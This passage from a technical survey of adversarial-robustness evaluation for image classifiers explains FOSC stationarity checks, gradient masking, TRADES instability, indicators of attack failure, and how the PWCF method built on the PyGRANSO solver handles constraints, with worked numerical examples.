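This is the most that a move within the budget could add to the loss if the loss were linear. It is never negative, because staying at $x^k$ adds nothing, and it is zero exactly when $x^k$ is stationary.

To compute it, we write $z - x^k$ as $(z - x^0) - (x^k - x^0)$. Only the first part depends on $z$. Its product with $g$ is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Therefore

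$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - (x^k - x^0) \cdot g.$$

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), the budget is 0.1 and the attack has so far changed the two pixels by (0.1, 0.05). The first term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the second is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the FOSC value is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. The first pixel is already at the correct edge of its range, so the whole value comes from the second pixel. Its gradient is negative, so it should be at −0.1. Moving it there would change it by −0.15 and raise a linear loss by (−1) × (−0.15) = 0.15. In general, each pixel contributes the size of its gradient times its distance from the edge that the gradient points towards.

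PGD computes the gradient at every step anyway, so checking for stationarity would take almost no extra computation. An evaluator could report the FOSC value for each image, or run more iterations only on the images where it is still large. A general solver such as PWCF already includes a test of this kind in its stopping rule.

The formula ignores the valid-image constraint. In the earlier example with pixels of 0.2 and 0.95, PGD ended at (0.30, 1.00), which is stationary because the second pixel cannot exceed 1. With a gradient of (1, 1), the formula gives 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, because it assumes that the second pixel could still move to 1.05. The correction is simple. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the smallest and largest changes that both constraints allow for pixel $i$, and $\delta_i$ is its current change, then

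$$c = \sum_i \max\big(g_i (u_i - \delta_i), \; g_i (l_i - \delta_i)\big),$$

which is zero in this example.

Two other limitations are harder to remove. The formula is undefined at a kink, and a gradient computed near a kink may not predict the loss on the other side. The value also grows in proportion to the loss, so no single threshold works for every network and loss function.

### What FOSC showed in adversarial training

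Wang and colleagues developed FOSC for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training images. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, then attacked the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell, both roughly linearly. They also followed the attack step by step on 20 randomly chosen images. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss settled at very different levels. This makes FOSC more practical to monitor than the loss, because the highest loss an attack can reach on a given image isn't known in advance.

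FOSC also revealed differences between training runs that the loss did not show. Wang and colleagues trained networks with PGD step sizes from ε down to ε/8, and steps of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust ones. The FOSC values of those networks' training examples were more concentrated near zero, but the distributions of the loss were almost the same for every step size.

Early in training, however, well-converged attacks did not help. Replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data) made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the permitted FOSC value from 0.5 to zero as training went on. On a large CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%. Under the strongest attack in the comparison, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

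### How gradient masking defeats the check

Gradient masking, often unintended, can make FOSC misleading, because FOSC is exactly zero whenever the gradient is zero, wherever the attack is.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 0.6, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is enough to change the prediction. At the original image, the FOSC value of the margin loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which equals the most the loss can rise within that budget.

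Multiplying both class scores by 200 raises the margin to 120 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to about $10^{-52}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this probability to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero and PGD cannot leave the original image. The FOSC value there is 0, the best possible value. The margin loss still has a gradient, with a FOSC value of 140, and a single step of size 0.1 raises the loss from −120 to +20. An evaluator should therefore check the size of the gradient as well as FOSC, and repeat the check with a loss that does not depend on rounded probabilities.

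This also happens in trained networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes image classifiers for voting data that often assigned all the probability to one of two classes. Attacks on two of the networks encountered gradients of exactly zero, which the study attributes to the limits of floating-point numbers. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

Gradients can also mislead an attack without being small. The defence examined in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) had a very spiky loss surface with many local extremes. Fixing its random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, although a significant local extreme remained. On a spiky surface the gradient keeps changing direction between steps, so an attack may never converge and its FOSC value can stay high.

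### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

High FOSC values accompanied masking in a study of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. TRADES minimises the cross-entropy on unperturbed images plus a penalty, weighted by β, for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times with different random seeds and found that some runs only appeared robust. The table compares two runs with identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1).

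| Test | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network appears about four points more robust than the regular one under PGD, but about ten points less robust under AutoAttack. Most of this correction comes from the gradient-free Square Attack, which was one of the weakest attacks on the regular network but beat both versions of APGD by more than six points on the unstable one.

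Li and colleagues classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With the settings above, 7 of 10 seeds were unstable. Across three batch sizes, all 30 runs with β = 1 were unstable, but only one of 30 with β = 6. These experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, the instability disappeared in all three runs with β = 3 but remained in all three with β = 1, where accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. These results are therefore good reason to be wary of low values of β, but weaker evidence against TRADES in general.

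FOSC revealed the problem during training, rising sharply in an unstable run while the PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly. Whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the same seeds, the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 to 4.5 points, about the same as in regular runs.

They interpret a smaller FOSC value as a sign of less gradient masking. This interpretation fits the rugged losses in their experiments, but the rescaled linear classifier is a counterexample. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites their explanation and classifies gradient masking as a "still evolving" problem. All the runs came from one group and used one network design, so an independent replication would be useful.

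### Six indicators of a failed attack

Evaluators need other checks if FOSC alone cannot identify every failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six, each with a remedy for the failure it detects.

| Indicator | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component with a simple approximation when computing gradients |
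| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes to the input or over runs of the network |
| Silent success | The last point is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
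| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the network but not the network itself | Include every component of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

Running the checks in this order saves computation. The evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few images (ten in the experiments), because poor gradients or unstable predictions would make a full run useless. After the full attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If these checks find nothing and the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the perturbation budget for a few images. An adversarial example must then exist, since the whole image space contains pictures of every class.

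Silent success was a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

They also re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 images each. One defence, an ensemble of diverse networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD. The check for incomplete optimisation gave a warning on every image, and 100 steps reduced the accuracy to 0%. Defensive distillation, which trains a network to give extremely confident outputs, needed a different remedy because its gradients were unavailable. Using the class scores directly lowered its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. The check had given no warning there because it detects late improvement, and an attack stuck on a flat surface doesn't improve.

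The last indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a budget on six robust image classifiers from recent papers. It failed on at least two of ten images for every classifier, and on all ten for one. They conclude that the published evaluations of all six are unreliable. The failures prove that APGD can miss adversarial examples that certainly exist. But an attack that fails far from the original image may still search a small neighbourhood well, so the failures don't show that the robust accuracy at 8/255 is wrong. As Pintor and colleagues stress, the absence of warnings doesn't prove that an evaluation is right either.

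### Whether the attack path predicts robustness

Recording an attack's whole path might give more information than recording only the final accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the paths of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each network. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

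Under attacks at a budget of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, since their robust accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness, but compares these curves with robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%.

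The gradient directions are better evidence for the same conclusion. Durgule measured the alignment of successive gradients, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At the first step, the average alignment was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Their robust accuracies at the attack's budget differed by only about two points, so the network with the smoother path was not much more or less robust than the other.

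Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks most clearly. This is partly true by construction, because the share of images that survive all 20 steps is close to the robust accuracy. The study, which covered one small architecture and one dataset, supports using attack paths to diagnose an attack but gives no reason to measure robustness with them.

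### Are more iterations, restarts and varied attacks enough?

Defenders of the usual practice can reply that these diagnostics are unnecessary. If an attack might have stopped too soon, researchers can run it for longer, restart it and add other kinds of attack. If the robust accuracy then hardly changes, the estimate is probably good.

Considerable evidence supports this view for conventional robust networks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) tested nearly 50 defended models with an attack that gradually drops some images to spend its iterations on the others. The attack found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for every model, but by only 0.1% on average. Stopping early therefore had little effect on AutoAttack's final figures for these models, even if many of its runs had not reached their best loss.

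Some defence papers now report such checks. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) gives the results of each attack in AutoAttack and of attacks computed on another network. It also reports that robustness falls as the budget grows, that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, and that averaging gradients over random runs does not weaken PGD. A different result on any of these last three checks would have suggested masking.

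But more iterations and restarts cannot help when the gradient is zero throughout the permitted set. On the distilled network, APGD left a robust accuracy of 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Using a variety of attacks also exposed the unstable TRADES run, and RobustBench now flags any model on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Even a variety of attacks may not be enough for an unusual defence. On a network with a deliberately irregular activation function, the two versions of APGD left robust accuracies of 35% and 28%, while a version of PGD that averaged over random changes to the input left 9%.

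*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. For each image, the evaluator keeps every layer of the network except the last and trains a new last layer to separate slightly perturbed copies of the image from copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. Every copy at the edge is then a known adversarial example for the modified network. If the attack cannot find an adversarial example, it is too weak to support a claim about the original network. The evaluator also tries random perturbations, because passing the test is weak evidence of a strong attack if random guessing can pass it too.

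Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 fell short of the required success rate of at least 95%. In one, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some internal statistics of the network change during the attack, an error that more restarts would not have fixed. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected it and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

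The test can also miss flaws, and two flawed evaluations passed it. One passed because the modified network was too easy to fool, with random perturbations already succeeding more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack was sound, but the evaluators had set it to push images away from the network's predicted class instead of the true one, so it corrected the network's mistake on some misclassified images.

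## Solving the problem with a constrained solver that reports on its own solution

The checks described so far are additions to attacks that stop after a preset number of steps. A general constrained solver computes a stationarity measure and a constraint violation at every iteration, because its stopping rule needs both. It also needs no projection. The user writes down what to minimise and which constraints must hold, in the form

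$$\min_{x'} \; F(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x') \le 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, p.$$

For the max-loss problem, the objective $F$ is the negative loss. The constraints are $d(x, x') - \varepsilon \le 0$ for the budget, and $-x'_j \le 0$ and $x'_j - 1 \le 0$ for each entry of the image. For the min-radius problem, $F$ is the distance, and the budget constraint is replaced by the requirement that a wrong class's score is at least as high as the true class's.

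### Why solvers for smooth problems do not fit

IPOPT and Knitro are established solvers for problems of this form. Both assume that the objective and the constraints have continuous gradients. Liang and colleagues rule them out because ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ distance have kinks.

A solver can fail on a function such as $|t|$, whose slope is −1 at $t = -0.001$ and 1 at $t = 0.001$. A solver designed for slopes that change gradually will step past the minimum at zero, then step past it again on the way back. A solver that stops when the gradient is small may never stop, because the slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum.

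Many of these solvers also expect the user to supply formulas for the gradients, which is impractical for a deep network. This obstacle is easier to remove. PyTorch, which many researchers use to build their networks, computes gradients automatically, so connecting it to a solver would eliminate the need for these formulas, although the kinks would remain.

Liang and colleagues argue from what the solvers require and report no trial of IPOPT or Knitro on robustness problems. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Curtis, Mitchell and Overton (2016), in *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization*, compared four methods, including SNOPT, a highly regarded solver for smooth problems, on 200 problems with kinks from the design of control systems. In one example they describe in detail, SNOPT lowered the objective the least of the four, and in another it seemed to stall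 before reaching a stationary point. Kungurtsev, Mitchell and Vyhlídal (2018), in *A Comparison of Nonsmooth, Nonconvex, Constrained Optimization Solvers*, take these results as proof that such problems need purpose-built solvers.

But in *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025), SLSQP, a SciPy solver for smooth problems, converged better and faster than PyGRANSO on problems that also have kinks. Those problems concern topological entropy, a measure of how chaotic a dynamical system is. Kinks are therefore a good reason to distrust a smooth solver, but they don't guarantee that it will fail. A direct test on image classifiers would be worthwhile.

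### From GRANSO to PyGRANSO

Curtis and colleagues called their method BFGS-SQP. SQP stands for sequential quadratic programming, which replaces a hard problem at each iteration with an easy quadratic one. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates curvature from gradients. An older method for the same kind of problem, SQP-GS, has a proof of convergence, but the number of gradients it samples around the current point grows in proportion to the number of unknowns. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 unknowns, that would mean thousands of gradients per iteration. BFGS-SQP usually needs only a few, whatever the size of the problem, but it has no proof of convergence.

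Kungurtsev and colleagues report that, on the control problems, BFGS-SQP was typically more than ten times as fast as SQP-GS and often gave solutions of competitive quality. But those problems were much smaller than image problems. The two that Curtis and colleagues describe in detail had 46 and 26 unknowns.

The original program, GRANSO, runs in MATLAB and requires hand-written gradients. PyGRANSO, its PyTorch version, computes gradients automatically, runs on graphics processors and solves the quadratic problems with OSQP, a fast open-source solver. Liang, Mitchell and Sun present it in *NCVX* (2022) as a general tool for constrained problems in deep learning. In an earlier paper, also cited as *NCVX* (2021), they compared the two versions on a single test problem and found matching results.

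### One iteration of BFGS-SQP

The method combines the objective and the constraints into one penalty function,

$$\phi(x') = \mu F(x') + v(x'), \qquad v(x') = \sum_i \max(c_i(x'), 0).$$

Here $v$ is the total constraint violation, which is zero exactly when $x'$ is feasible, and $\mu$ is a positive weight on the objective.

Let $t$ be the change in a one-pixel image, with loss $3t$, subject only to a budget of $t \le 0.1$. Then $F = -3t$ and $\phi = -3\mu t + \max(t - 0.1, 0)$. With $\mu = 1$, the slope of $\phi$ is −3 inside the budget and −2 outside it, so $\phi$ keeps falling as $t$ increases. With $\mu = 0.25$, the slope is −0.75 inside and +0.25 outside, so the minimum is at $t = 0.1$, the correct answer. Any positive $\mu$ below 1/3 also works. In a real problem nobody knows this threshold in advance, so the solver has to find a suitable $\mu$ as it runs.

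**The direction.** At the current point $x_k$, the solver replaces the objective and every constraint with linear approximations and adds a quadratic term for the curvature. The search direction $u$ is the solution of

$$\min_{u,\,s} \;\; \mu \nabla F(x_k) \cdot u + \sum_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2} u^{\top} H_k u \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x_k) + \nabla c_i(x_k) \cdot u \le s_i, \quad s_i \ge 0.$$

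Each $s_i$ is the violation of constraint $i$ that the linear approximation predicts after the step, and $H_k$ is the current estimate of curvature. In practice, the solver works on an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 for each constraint. The direction is then

$$u = -H_k^{-1}\Big(\mu \nabla F(x_k) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla c_i(x_k)\Big).$$

The constraint gradients correct the ordinary descent direction. The dual problem grows with the number of constraints, which becomes important for images.

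The solver applies the **steering rule** before accepting a direction. It calculates how much the direction should reduce the constraint violation, according to the linear approximations. If the predicted reduction is less than a fixed fraction of the current violation, the solver computes a reference direction with $\mu = 0$, which ignores the objective, to find how much reduction is possible. It then lowers $\mu$ step by step until the direction achieves a fixed fraction of that reduction or it has made a set number of attempts.

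In the one-pixel example, suppose the search starts at $t = 0$ with $\mu = 1$ and $H = 1$, and each reduction halves $\mu$.

| μ | Direction | Predicted violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

The starting point is feasible, and the reference direction is to stay there, which gives no violation. The rule therefore rejects the first two directions and accepts the third, which leads to the edge of the budget.

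Curtis and colleagues compared the steering rule with a simpler scheme that ran BFGS at a fixed $\mu$ and checked every 20 iterations whether to lower it. In one of their examples, BFGS-SQP made progress towards a feasible solution immediately, while the simpler scheme needed well over 100 iterations to make real progress because it kept $\mu$ too high for too long.

**The line search.** The solver now decides how far to move along $u$. It tries a step length $\alpha$ and checks two conditions, which carry the names of Armijo and Wolfe:

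$$\phi(x_k + \alpha u) \le \phi(x_k) + a\,\alpha\,\nabla\phi(x_k)\cdot u, \qquad \nabla\phi(x_k + \alpha u)\cdot u \ge b\,\nabla\phi(x_k)\cdot u,$$

with constants $0 < a < b < 1$. The Armijo condition requires the penalty function to fall by a reasonable fraction of the predicted amount, which excludes steps that are too long. The Wolfe condition requires the downward slope to have flattened, which excludes steps that are too short. If a step length fails, the solver tries another. This replaces the step-size schedule of PGD, where every step goes ahead whether or not it improves the loss. The price is that each trial requires another run of the network, and if no trial succeeds, the solver stops.

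**The BFGS update.** Finally, the solver revises its estimate of curvature. Let $\Delta x$ be the step just taken and $\Delta g$ the change in the gradient of the penalty function. The new estimate is

$$H_{k+1} = H_k - \frac{H_k \Delta x \, \Delta x^{\top} H_k}{\Delta x^{\top} H_k \Delta x} + \frac{\Delta g \, \Delta g^{\top}}{\Delta g^{\top} \Delta x}.$$

The updated Hessian estimate $H_{k+1}$ satisfies $H_{k+1} \Delta x = \Delta g$, so it reproduces the change in the gradient over the latest step. The first estimate is the identity matrix, which assumes the same curvature in every direction.

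Kinks do less harm here than one might expect. If a step of 0.01 crosses the kink of $|t|$, the slope changes by 2, so the estimated curvature is 2/0.01 = 200. The next step will then be short across the kink but can remain long in directions where the function is smooth. Curtis and colleagues cite earlier work by Lewis and Overton, who argued that these extreme curvature estimates help BFGS on functions with kinks.

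### When the solver stops

Because the gradient may not shrink near a kink, the stopping rule uses gradients from several recent points close to the current one and checks whether some weighted average of them is nearly zero. For $|t|$, the gradients at −0.001 and 0.001 are −1 and 1. Their average is zero, which correctly indicates a minimum between the two points.

With constraints, the combination includes their gradients too:

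$$\Big\| H_k^{-1} \Big( \sum_j \sigma_j \nabla F(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij} \nabla c_i(x_j) \Big) \Big\|_2 < \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(x_k) < \tau_v.$$

The index $j$ runs over the recent points. The weights $\sigma_j$ are non-negative and add up to $\mu$, and the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ lie between 0 and 1. The solver chooses both sets of weights by solving a second quadratic problem, which favors a short combination, as measured using the curvature estimate, and penalizes weight on constraints that are not yet tight. The solver stops successfully when the length of the combination is below the tolerance $\tau$ and the constraint violation is below $\tau_v$. The length and the violation form the solver certificate.

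In the one-pixel example with $\mu = 0.25$, the objective's gradient is −3 and the constraint's is 1. At $t = 0.1$, a constraint weight of 0.75 gives 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, so the stationarity test succeeds. At $t = 0.05$, the quadratic problem gives a weight of 0.70 because the constraint still has slack. The weighted sum of the gradients has length 0.05, equal to the remaining distance to the solution. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver would therefore keep running.

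The solver discards its stored gradients whenever it takes a large step, because gradients from distant points could cancel even if there is no minimum nearby. A run that reaches the iteration limit still returns the same two numbers, so the user can see which test it failed and by how much.

### Folding thousands of constraints into a few

Liang and colleagues found that unmodified PyGRANSO could be slow on robustness problems and give poor solutions. One reason is the number of constraints. The valid-image constraint is two inequalities per entry, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and larger photographs can have hundreds of thousands of entries. The solver handles all these inequalities in both quadratic problems at every iteration. If the stopping rule uses gradients from 10 points, its quadratic problem has 61,460 unknowns for 6,144 image constraints and one budget constraint. With only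 two constraints, it would have 30.

Constraint folding makes this reduction. An inequality $c_i \le 0$ holds exactly when $\max(c_i, 0) = 0$, so a whole group of inequalities holds exactly when

$$\big\| \big( \max(c_1, 0), \dots, \max(c_m, 0) \big) \big\|_2 \le 0.$$

Any function that is zero only when all its inputs are zero could replace the ℓ2 norm. A group can also include an equality constraint by using its absolute value. PWCF folds each group of constraints separately, so the image constraints become one constraint and the distance constraints another.

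Take an image with three entries, $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9)$, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and the candidate $x' = (0.35, 0.5, 1.05)$.

| Entry | Original | Candidate | Excess over the budget | Excess over the image range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Folded violation | | | 0.071 | 0.05 |

The folded distance violation is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.071$, and the folded image violation is 0.05 because only one entry is out of range. The total violation is their sum, about 0.121. PGD would make this candidate feasible in one step by clipping it to (0.30, 0.50, 1.00). PWCF reduces the violation over several iterations and may leave a small amount. The extra iterations make more sense for distances that, unlike ℓ∞, have no simple projection.

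Folding replaces many linear constraints with one that has kinks, which would make the problem harder for a solver designed for smooth functions. Engineers have long folded constraints in design problems, but Liang and colleagues found few uses in machine learning and suspect that the kinks discourage people from trying it. In their example, a max-loss problem in ℓ2 on one CIFAR-10 image, folding greatly reduced both the time and the number of iterations the solver needed to reach an acceptable solution.

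The formula also has a drawback that Liang and colleagues do not discuss. A folded constraint equals zero throughout the feasible region, so its gradient there is zero too. At a point well inside the region, the linear approximation therefore predicts no violation for a step of any length, and the steering rule does not lower $\mu$. The boundary affects the calculation only when the line search tries a point beyond it or an iterate lands outside the region.

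### Rewriting the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances

The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every entry except the one with that change. (When several entries tie, the gradient is undefined, and the solver uses a subgradient, a substitute that can be non-zero only for the tied entries.) If 1,000 entries exceed the budget by different amounts, the solver can use the gradient to correct only the largest, and then another entry becomes the largest. Progress is slow because each iteration may adjust only a handful of entries.

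PWCF therefore writes the ℓ∞ budget as a separate limit for each entry,

$$-\varepsilon \le x_i - x'_i \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

and folds these limits into one constraint. The gradient of the folded constraint has a non-zero value for every entry that exceeds its limit. In the three-entry example, it is (0.71, 0, 0.71).

In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier version of PWCF on an ℓ∞ problem from CIFAR-10 with the original constraint, with separate limits but no folding, and with both changes. Only the run with both changes finished within the 600-second limit. Separate limits avoid the sparse gradients but create thousands of new constraints, so they need folding to be practical.

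In the min-radius problem, the distance is the objective, and folding applies only to constraints. For ℓ∞, PWCF introduces a new unknown $t$ for the radius and solves

$$\min_{x',\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x'_i| \le t \;\text{ for every } i,$$

together with the decision and image constraints. The candidate in the three-entry example breaks the new constraint at $t = 0.1$ and satisfies it at $t = 0.15$. For ℓ1, every entry has its own limit $t_i$, and the objective is the sum of the $t_i$:

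$$\min_{x',\,t} \; \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x'_i| \le t_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

This doubles the number of unknowns, to 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Liang and colleagues tested the ℓ1 version on 18 CIFAR-10 images, and it gave a smaller radius than the original form on 17 of them, usually by a wide margin. All the solutions met the feasibility tolerance, so a smaller radius means a better solution. Neither the ℓ2 distance nor the ℓ1 budget in the max-loss problem needs this change.

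### Balancing the objective and the constraints

The steering rule can lower the weight on the objective but never raise it. If the objective starts out tiny compared with the constraint violation, the solver will work on reducing the violation and hardly improve the objective.

In the ℓ∞ radius problem, the objective and the folded constraint have different scales. The radius $t$ is usually around 0.01 to 0.1, while the folded constraint is the Euclidean norm of a vector with thousands of entries. If every entry of a CIFAR-10 image exceeds its limit by 0.03, the folded violation is $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66$. PWCF therefore minimises $t\sqrt{n}$ instead of $t$, where $n$ is the number of entries. The best perturbation stays the same, and a radius of 0.03 now gives an objective of 1.66 too.

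Liang and colleagues show the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. Without rescaling, the line search failed at about iteration 25, and the solver ended with a much larger radius. They had set both tolerances to $10^{-8}$, so a loose stopping rule cannot explain the poor result.

In the max-loss problem the imbalance usually goes the other way. The cross-entropy and margin losses have no upper limit, so the solver can keep raising the loss outside the budget instead of returning to it, as in the one-pixel example with $\mu = 1$. PWCF limits the margin loss to 0.01:

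$$F(x') = -\min\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ML}}(x'), \; 0.01\big).$$

Once the loss reaches 0.01, its gradient vanishes and only the constraints influence the solver's direction, so it moves back towards the feasible region. The solution is then an adversarial example, which is enough to measure robust accuracy, though it is not usually the most damaging one within the budget.

The clipping limit for cross-entropy is $\ln K$, the value above which a mistake is certain. In an ℓ2 example on one CIFAR-10 image, both losses reached a feasible solution within a few iterations with clipping, but progressed slowly towards feasibility without it.

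Clipping works less well for cross-entropy. As the probability of the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the magnitude of the slope of $-\log p$ grows from about 1.1 to 10, so the objective gains influence just when the constraints should have more. Liang and colleagues think this is why PWCF gives weak results with cross-entropy in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They recommend no remedy, so the margin loss is the better choice when using PWCF with these distances.

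### Choosing a starting point in two stages

Like AutoAttack, PWCF uses several random starting points. To save time, it does not run all of them to the end:

1. The solver runs for a small number of iterations from each starting point. If any of the results are feasible, PWCF selects the one with the best objective. Otherwise, it selects the one with the smallest constraint violation.
2. The solver starts again from the starting point that led to the selected result and continues until it passes both tests or reaches the iteration limit.

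Liang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that PWCF usually finds a reasonable solution early in a run and then only refines it. But a start that progresses slowly at first might have led to a better solution. With ten starts, losing one is unlikely to matter often, but they do not report a comparison with ten full runs.

The published settings are as follows.

| Setting | Max-loss problem | Min-radius problem |
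|---|---|---|
| Random starting points | 10 | 10 |
| Iterations from each, first stage | 20 | 50 |
| Iteration limit, second stage | 400 | 4,000 |
| Stationarity tolerance | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Constraint-violation tolerance | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

A max-loss problem can therefore take up to 600 iterations per image, and a min-radius problem up to 4,500. For their main experiments, Liang and colleagues raised some of these limits as a precaution because the networks differed in size. The first stage of the max-loss problem had 40 iterations per start. For the min-radius problem on ImageNet-100, the first stage had 200 iterations and the second had up to 5,000.

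### How much tuning remains

The 2022 paper claims that PWCF needs "little to zero parameter-tuning". This is fair for the step size, the most troublesome setting of PGD, because PWCF's line search chooses it at every iteration and none of the experiments required a step-size schedule.

The user also chooses the numbers of starts and iterations, which depend on the network. Liang and colleagues suggest tuning them on a small subset of images. The two tolerances, also set by the user, determine how accurate a solution has to be before the solver stops, and so how long it runs. The results depend heavily on the user's choice of loss.

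A user who adopts a new distance also has to check whether its gradients are sparse and whether the objective and the violation have similar sizes, and decide whether to fold its constraints. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ and the clipping value of 0.01 suit the problems for which Liang and colleagues chose them. As with APGD, the designers did much of the tuning in advance.

The two versions of PWCF show how much such details can matter. In 2022, Liang and colleagues kept images valid by clipping them inside the network and limited cross-entropy to 10. In 2023, they used a folded image constraint and limited cross-entropy to $\ln K$. Both tests used the same CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. With the margin loss, robust accuracy under PWCF fell from 72.8% to 68.2%, so the newer version was the stronger attack. With cross-entropy, it rose from 73.6% to 88.7%, only two percentage points below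 the clean accuracy. They did not report which change caused these differences, but a user who made the wrong choice could have overestimated robustness by many percentage points.

The evidence for the individual adaptations is also thin. Apart from the 18 images used for the ℓ1 radius, it consists of example runs on single images. These runs illustrate the problems well, and each adaptation has a sensible mathematical reason, but the runs cannot show how often an adaptation helps or by how much.

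### The case for PWCF

Liang and colleagues argue that their method, PWCF, is reliable and general. Existing attacks stop at a fixed iteration limit, while PWCF stops when its solution meets the tolerances. If PWCF reaches its iteration limit first, the user can decide whether to continue by checking the stationarity measure, the constraint violation and the objective. A user of APGD can check only the loss, unless they add a measure such as FOSC.

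PWCF requires only that the distance have a gradient almost everywhere, whereas PGD needs a projection for each distance, and most distances have no formula for their projection. The 2022 *NCVX* paper illustrates the difference with an attack under a perceptual distance, which compares images by the internal features of a pretrained network. The user writes a few lines of code to define the loss, the distance and the budget.

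Liang and colleagues recommend PWCF as an addition to the standard packages, not as a replacement for AutoAttack. They say it is not meant to beat the best existing attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and they consider it too slow for adversarial training. For evaluation, they argue that a reliable solution should take priority over a fast one. This is reasonable for a final evaluation on a few hundred images, though it depends on how much one can learn about a solution from the solver's two numbers.

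Anyone who wants to try the method should use a recent release of the software. According to Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, PyGRANSO 1.1.0 fixed a memory leak and stopped gradients from accumulating in deep-learning problems. Either fault could disrupt a long series of attacks. The PyGRANSO documentation also has advice on torch.compile, a PyTorch function that can speed up a network by compiling it. The 2025 entropy study gives a reason to try a second solver as well. Its problems were very different from image classification, but there were the same reasons to expect PyGRANSO to do better.

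## What a stationary point is when the network has kinks, and why it is hard to test

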